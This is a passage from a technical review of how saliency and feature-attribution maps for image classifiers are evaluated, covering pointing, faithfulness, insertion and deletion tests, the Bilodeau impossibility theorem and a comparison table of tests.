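| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
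| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Random baseline | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

A map can get a perfect pointing score even if half of its total attribution lies outside the object. The ranking of attribution methods also depends on the network. The rank correlation between two networks' pointing results averaged 0.35, and it was 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2. A ranking from a convolutional network is therefore not reliable for a transformer.

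The faithfulness results were much less clear than the localisation results. One score, faithfulness correlation, replaces 224 randomly chosen pixels at a time and correlates the fall in the output with the total attribution of those pixels. Its averages for all methods and networks lay between −0.072 and 0.085, and a statistical test found no consistent difference between methods (p = 0.57).

The settings probably explain much of this. Each replacement changed one pixel in 224, which is unlikely to affect the output much, and each correlation used only 20 replacements. Correlations computed from 20 pairs of unrelated values have a standard deviation of about 0.23, and the spread that Nishankar and colleagues observed between photographs was 0.22 to 0.25. They also discarded the sign of every attribution before scoring, which disadvantages methods that distinguish evidence for the class from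 evidence against it.

A second score, the faithfulness estimate, is calculated by removing 448 pixels at a time. It separates the methods slightly better, but not significantly after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.055). Nishankar and colleagues do not correlate it with pointing, but the correlation can be calculated from their published averages for the 11 methods that run on every network. The rank correlation is 0.60 on the smaller EfficientViT, 0.32 on ResNet-50 and −0.90 on PVT-v2, and it is negative on six of the eight networks. The exact values mean little because the differences between methods are so uncertain, but they do not support using pointing as a substitute for faithfulness.

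In response to the weak faithfulness results, Nishankar and colleagues recommend, among other things, more use of localisation against a known answer. Localisation separated the methods clearly (p < 0.001), which makes it reliable but does not make it a valid measure of faithfulness.

*Playing the Network Backward*, also from 2026, shows that which method wins can depend on a small detail of the scoring. On a vision transformer, KernelSHAP had the best pointing score, 0.961. Its maps give each segment of the picture a single value, so the highest "point" is a whole region, and the test counted a hit if any pixel of that region was on the object. When the researchers instead scored one pixel drawn at random from the region, KernelSHAP lost its lead. The measures agreed more about the worst method. In the main comparison, the plain gradient came last on all eight measures of localisation, faithfulness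 and stability.

### Different properties or bad measurements

Two tests may disagree because they measure different things. In the photograph of two seals, for example, a map that marks only one seal should score well on the insertion test and badly on the deletion test.

The other possibility is that the tests measure the same property, but poorly. Noise alone can make a strong correlation look weak. A standard formula in psychometrics gives the observed correlation as the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. If the reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, two tests of the same property will show a correlation of only 0.4.

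Several kinds of evidence could separate these explanations:

- **Repeating one test.** A tester can run it again with other photographs, random seeds or fills. If the order of methods changes, the test has a measurement problem, because the property it is supposed to measure has not changed.
- **Sorting photographs by redundancy.** Some photographs, as Shitole and colleagues found, have several separate sufficient regions. If insertion and deletion conflict mainly in these, they are probably measuring different properties. If they conflict equally often elsewhere, the fill or the texture of the maps is a likelier cause.
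- **Using a network with a known answer.** If a network needs both of two marks, and another needs either one, the tester can calculate what each test should give for a chosen map. Any departure from that is an error of measurement.

The first kind of evidence already exists, and it counts against single-pixel deletion. None of the studies above reports the second kind, although looking for it would require only existing methods. The third kind exists in part. In the hand-built network of Zhang and colleagues, unfamiliar replacement colours removed nearly all of the agreement between insertion scores and the known answer, which is a measurement problem.

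On present evidence, box tests and deletion tests disagree mostly because they measure different properties, since there are clear cases, such as the spoon beside the chocolate sauce, where they should disagree. The disagreements among deletion-type scores look more like bad measurement, because changes in fill and texture produce them too easily.

### What the impossibility results cover

It may seem pointless to improve the tests if no attribution map can be trusted anyway. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a result that readers sometimes take this way. It concerns methods with two properties, which integrated gradients and SHAP both have:

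- A method is complete if the attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output on a baseline, such as a black image.
- A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that when such methods are applied to model classes as rich as ordinary neural networks, a user who sees only the attributions can't be sure of predicting how small changes in a feature affect the output any better than by random guessing.

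Three models with a single feature show why. Each consists of two straight lines, and the table gives the output at three inputs.

| Model | f(0) | f(0.5) | f(1) | Effect of lowering x slightly from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | None |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | Output falls |
| C | 0 | 2 | 1 | Output rises |

With a baseline of 0, completeness forces the attribution at x = 1 to be 1 in all three cases, even though the models behave in opposite ways near the input. The plain gradient, which does not satisfy completeness, differs between them.

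The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't prove that integrated gradients fails on a given photograph. Bilodeau and colleagues also report failures on average, both in theory for a family of polynomial models and in experiments on eight datasets, so the problem isn't confined to contrived models. The theorem doesn't apply to learned masks or to other methods without the two properties. It also concerns small changes. In the example, the attribution is exactly right about a large change, because setting x to 0 lowers the output by 1 in every model. It may not be right about large changes when features interact. In the earlier case of f = x₁ × x₂, each feature gets half the credit, although deleting either one removes the whole output.

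The paper's theorem concerns what a user can infer from complete and linear attributions. Sarpong and Commey cite it more broadly, as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements and that disagreement between methods is therefore unavoidable. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and shows that assigning scores to groups of features can avoid it.

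The theorem does not cover tests that edit the image directly, because the tester runs the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what the user needs to know and then querying the model repeatedly. If blurring the spoon lowers the probability of "chocolate sauce", that is an observation about the model, and no theorem about attributions can undermine it. However, it applies only to that edit, and other edits need separate tests.

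### The tests side by side

| Test | Question it answers | Assumption it needs | Control to report with it | Failure it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation test | Does the map cover the annotated object? | The classifier uses the whole object and nothing else | Centre baseline, with thresholds chosen the same way for every method | A map that outlines the object while the classifier relies on the background |
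| Pointing game | Is the map's highest point on the object? | The strongest evidence lies on the object | Random point and centre baseline | Meaningless values everywhere except at the peak |
| Deletion, or smallest destroying region | Does the prediction need the marked region? | The score falls because evidence is gone, and the fill has little effect of its own | Random map, a region of the same shape elsewhere, and several removal operators | Omission of other evidence that the prediction also needs |
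| Insertion, or smallest sufficient region | Is the marked region enough for the prediction? | The classifier responds to the kept pixels and not to the shape of the fill | Central blob, and a map made for a label that the network rejects | Omission of a second region that would also be enough |
| Retraining after removal (ROAR) | Do the remaining pixels still allow a new network to classify the image? | The new network uses the same evidence as the original | Random regions of the same shape, and a network trained on the masks alone | Reliance on evidence that the new network can replace |
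| Change of output neuron | Does the map depend on the chosen output? | The two outputs rely on different evidence | Random map, and the change in both logits when each region is deleted | A map that differs between classes but marks the wrong pixels |
| Weight randomisation | Does the map depend on the network's weights? | A different network should have a visibly different map | Edge detector | A map that changes with the weights and is wrong for all of them |
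| Grid pointing game | Does the attribution fall in the cell that shows the class? | The other cells do not affect the class's score, which DiFull guarantees by disconnecting them | Uniform map, which scores 1/n² | Wrong attribution within the correct cell |
| Planted mark or hand-set weights | Does the map find a region that the model must use? | The method behaves similarly on ordinary networks | For a planted mark, accuracy with and without it; for hand-set weights, the calculated effect of each pixel | Errors that occur only with natural photographs and ordinary training |
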